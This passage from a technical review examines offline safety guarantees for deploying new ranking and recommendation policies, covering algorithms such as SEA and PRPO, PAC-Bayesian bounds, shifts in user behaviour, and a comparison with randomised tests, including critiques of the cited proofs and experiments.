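Much of the later work treats each search or page view as a separate decision. This is a contextual bandit problem, in which the system observes a situation, takes one action and sees the reward of that action only. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, propose an algorithm called SEA. It trains a new policy on the deployed policy's log and uses the empirical Bernstein inequality to compute lower and upper confidence bounds on each policy's performance. When the new policy's lower bound reaches the deployed policy's upper bound, SEA deploys the new policy and continues to learn from its log.

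When each record is a single decision, the range $b$ in the inequality is only the largest reward divided by the smallest logged probability. If the largest reward is 1 and the smallest probability is 1%, $b$ is 100. With 10,000 records and $\delta = 0.05$, the term containing $b$ is 0.086 for each policy, so the new policy must look better by at least 0.17. With a million records, the difference required by this term falls to 0.0017.

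Jagerman and colleagues prove that at any given time SEA avoids deploying a worse policy with probability at least $1-2\delta$, which is 90% for the $\delta = 0.05$ used in their experiments. However, SEA trains and tests the new policy on the same log, which violates the assumptions of the inequality used in the proof. It also repeats the test after every record, and the theorem does not limit the probability of at least one mistake over the whole run.

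The ranking experiments used three public datasets of human judgements of document relevance, with simulated clicks. The old ranker was trained on 0.1% of these judgements. The table shows the average gain over the old ranker during 10 million searches, measured on a scale from 0 to 1 where scores are higher when relevant documents are nearer the top. "No bounds" is a version of SEA that deploys a new policy as soon as its estimated performance is higher than the current policy's. The online learner adjusts its rankings as it goes, without a safety test.

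| Clicks | Dataset | SEA | No bounds | Online learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate noise | MSLR-WEB10K | 0.063 | 0.093 | 0.073 |
| Moderate noise | Yahoo | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.064 |
| Moderate noise | Istella-s | 0.058 | 0.060 | 0.056 |
| Nearly random | MSLR-WEB10K | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.085 |
| Nearly random | Yahoo | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.040 |
| Nearly random | Istella-s | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.014 |

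In the nearly random case, users clicked the most relevant documents they looked at 60% of the time and irrelevant ones 40% of the time. SEA avoided a loss on one dataset but missed large gains on the other two. The version without the bounds gained nothing either, so the bounds did not cause the missed gains. Both versions had to learn from noisy clicks on the old ranker's results, while the online learner could try new rankings immediately.

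SEA never deployed a worse policy, but neither did the version without bounds, so these tests do not show that the bounds prevented any harm. The starting point was so weak that most rankers that looked better probably were better.

### Limiting changes in exposure

Importance weighting of whole rankings fails when there are billions of possible rankings. Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2023), in *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization*, weight individual documents instead. They assume that users click a document if they look at it and find it relevant, and that the chance of looking depends only on the document's position. Each click on document $d$ gets the weight $e(d)/e_0(d)$, where $e(d)$ is the chance that users look at $d$ under the new ranker and $e_0(d)$ is the chance under the old one. In their simulation, the chance of looking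 is $1/k^2$ at position $k$, so a click on a document that moves from third place to first counts nine times.

With probability $1-\delta$, a ranker's expected number of clicks per search satisfies

$$\rho(\pi) \ge \hat\rho(\pi) - \sqrt{\frac{Z}{N}\cdot\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\,d_2}, \qquad d_2 = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_d \frac{e(d)^2}{e_0(d)}$$

where $N$ is the number of logged searches and $Z$ is the total of the chances $e(d)$, about 1.46 with five positions. (The full definition averages $d_2$ over searches.) If the two rankers give every document the same exposure, $d_2$ is 1. Suppose the old ranker shows A, B, C, D, E. Changing this to A, C, B, E, D moves four documents but raises $d_2$ only to 1.19. Swapping A and E moves two and raises it to 17.4, because a document that few users saw now gets most of the attention.

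The method returns the ranker with the highest lower bound, without a separate safety test. When data are scarce, this ranker stays close to the old one. The next table shows ranking quality on the same kind of scale as before.

| Dataset | Old ranker | Unguarded, 400 searches | Guarded, 400 searches | Either method, a billion searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 0.677 | 0.659 | 0.677 | 0.730 |
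| MSLR-WEB30k | 0.435 | 0.389 | 0.434 | 0.48 |
| Istella | 0.635 | 0.576 | 0.635 | 0.706 |

The guarded method matched the old ranker after about 125 to 400 searches, whereas the unguarded one needed 1,100 to 11,000. The guard prevented the early losses and barely reduced performance in the long run.

These results do not follow from the theorem. Nor does the theorem show that optimising the bound guarantees a ranker at least as good as the production one, though *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, repeats that claim. The penalty is above zero even for the production ranker, whose $d_2$ is 1. With 400 searches and $\delta = 0.05$, it is 0.26 clicks per search, while the best and worst possible rankings in the simulation differ by at most 0.15. Reducing the penalty to 0.01 takes about 278,000 searches.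 In addition, the inequality applies only to a single ranker chosen in advance, but the method uses the same data to pick the best of many.

The position model is another weak point, because users often click the top result out of trust in the search engine, even if it is irrelevant. Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2024), in *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, extend the bound to such clicks and to doubly robust estimates. In simulations, their method reached the old ranker's quality within about 500 searches, while the doubly robust method without the bound did much worse than the old ranker on small logs. However, they ran their method with $\delta = 0.95$, for which the theorem guarantees only 5% confidence.

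A further simulation modeled users who tend to click what they don't want. The guarded method got worse as data accumulated, even with $\delta = 0.01$, because its penalty shrinks with more data even when the click model is wrong.

Gupta and colleagues' alternative, proximal ranking policy optimisation (PRPO), makes no assumption about users. It limits the ratio between a document's new and old weight in the quality measure, and any change beyond the limit adds nothing to the training objective. With a typical measure and a limit of 1.15, moving a document from sixth place to fourth can improve the objective, but moving it higher adds nothing more. Gupta and colleagues prove that for any chosen maximum loss, some limit is strict enough to keep the loss within it. This guarantee is not probabilistic, and a limit that prevents large losses also prevents large gains.

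With fixed limits, the largest drops under the hostile users were about 12%, 10% and 20% on the three datasets. But PRPO's good results with ordinary users came from limits that widen as data accumulate. After 100,000 searches, those limits allow a document's weight to grow a thousandfold, so they provide no protection. The experiments therefore show fast learning with widening limits and resistance to misleading clicks with fixed ones, but not both together.

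### Bounds that hold for every policy at once

PAC-Bayesian bounds allow a site to search and test on the same data, because they hold for all policies simultaneously. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) They apply to a probability distribution $Q$ over policies, from which the site draws a policy at random for each decision. Before looking at the data, the user chooses a reference distribution $P$, for example one centred on the old policy. One simple version states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

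$$\rho(Q) \ge \hat\rho(Q) - b\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $b$ is the largest possible weighted reward. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero if $Q$ equals $P$ and grows as they move apart. If $P$ spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 policies and $Q$ selects one of them, KL is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$, which has a similar effect to a Bonferroni correction. Despite the name, the guarantee is frequentist, and it remains valid if $P$ is a poor guess. The site can deploy $Q$ if the bound exceeds the old policy's performance.

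This version is too loose for rare clicks. With a million records, $b = 20$, $\delta = 0.05$ and the same choice among 1,000 policies, it subtracts about 0.06 from a click rate of perhaps 0.004. Other versions, such as the empirical Bernstein bound, use the variance of the weighted rewards.

*PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees* (2022) applies the approach to logged single decisions. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (Flynn, Reeb and colleagues, 2022) compares several bounds experimentally. An offline algorithm learned randomised neural-network policies with competitive rewards and non-vacuous guarantees, while the bounds for online algorithms were loose. A lower bound on reward is non-vacuous if it is higher than the lowest possible reward, but it can still be below the old policy's performance, in which case it does not justify switching to the new policy.

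### When users change

All these guarantees assume that future users will behave like those in the log. Thomas calls this kind of assumption "often false", and Thomas and colleagues note that companies commonly retrain their advertising policies every day because user behavior changes.

Suppose that in December users click gift advertisements 0.6% of the time and all others 0.4% of the time. The old policy shows gifts on half of all visits and the new one on 90%, so the new policy raises the click rate from 0.50% to 0.58%. In January, the click rate for gift advertisements falls to 0.3% and the rate for others stays the same, so the old policy would get 0.35% and the new one 0.31%. A larger December log would have made the site more confident in the new policy, even though it performs worse than the old one in January.

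If all click rates had fallen by the same proportion, the new policy would still be better. A site should therefore compare the two policies over the same period. A requirement $\rho^-$ fixed in November could let a worse policy pass in December because users click more before Christmas.

Using only recent data reduces the problem but leaves less data for computing the bound. A site with 300,000 new users a day collects 2 million trajectories in a week. A small company that collects 25,000 a week would need 80 weeks to reach the same number, and much of its log would be out of date by then. SEA has a related problem because it averages over its entire log, giving last year's clicks the same weight as yesterday's.

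More users per day do not reduce the uncertainty caused by conditions changing from day to day. Suppose the new policy's gain averages 0.06 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points between days. Two weeks of data contain only 14 independent observations of this variation, however many users visit each day. If the daily gains are normally distributed, the new policy does worse than the old one on about 12% of days.

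### Comparison with a small randomised test

Unlike a hospital, a website can often test a new policy by using it for a random group of visitors. In the first Adobe simulation, a randomised test with a normal approximation would need about 11,000 users per group to detect the improvement 80% of the time at $\delta = 0.05$, assuming a user's clicks are independent. For the second company, it would need about 14,000 per group. The offline bound used 2 million trajectories in the first case and 100,000 in the second.

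Part of this difference comes from the exact bound. But if the first company knew the old policy's performance and applied the empirical Bernstein bound directly to users of the new policy, it would need about 33,000 users on average. Most of the extra data is therefore needed because of the importance weights. A randomised test also measures how current users behave and does not require logged probabilities, although its result can become outdated in the same way.

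Collecting logged data can also reduce clicks. At the second company, random choice had a click rate of 0.27%, compared with 0.432% under the old policy, so giving a tenth of users random advertisements reduces total clicks by almost 4%. However, the site can use the same log to evaluate any number of candidate policies, whereas each user in a randomised test tries only one.

An offline guarantee is therefore most useful when there are many candidates to screen, when even a brief trial of a bad policy would be costly, or when the outcome takes a long time to appear. If the goal is to get subscribers to renew after a year, a new test takes a year. A log that is at least a year old already contains renewals, but it is more likely than a recent log to be out of date.

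A site can use the offline bound to decide which policy may enter a small test. Thomas and colleagues did this in their simulator. After the bound from 5 million old trajectories supported the new policy, they ran the policy for another million trajectories and recalculated the bound from all 6 million. The bound rose to about 0.081 clicks per user (the paper prints 0.81), which supported keeping the new policy in use.
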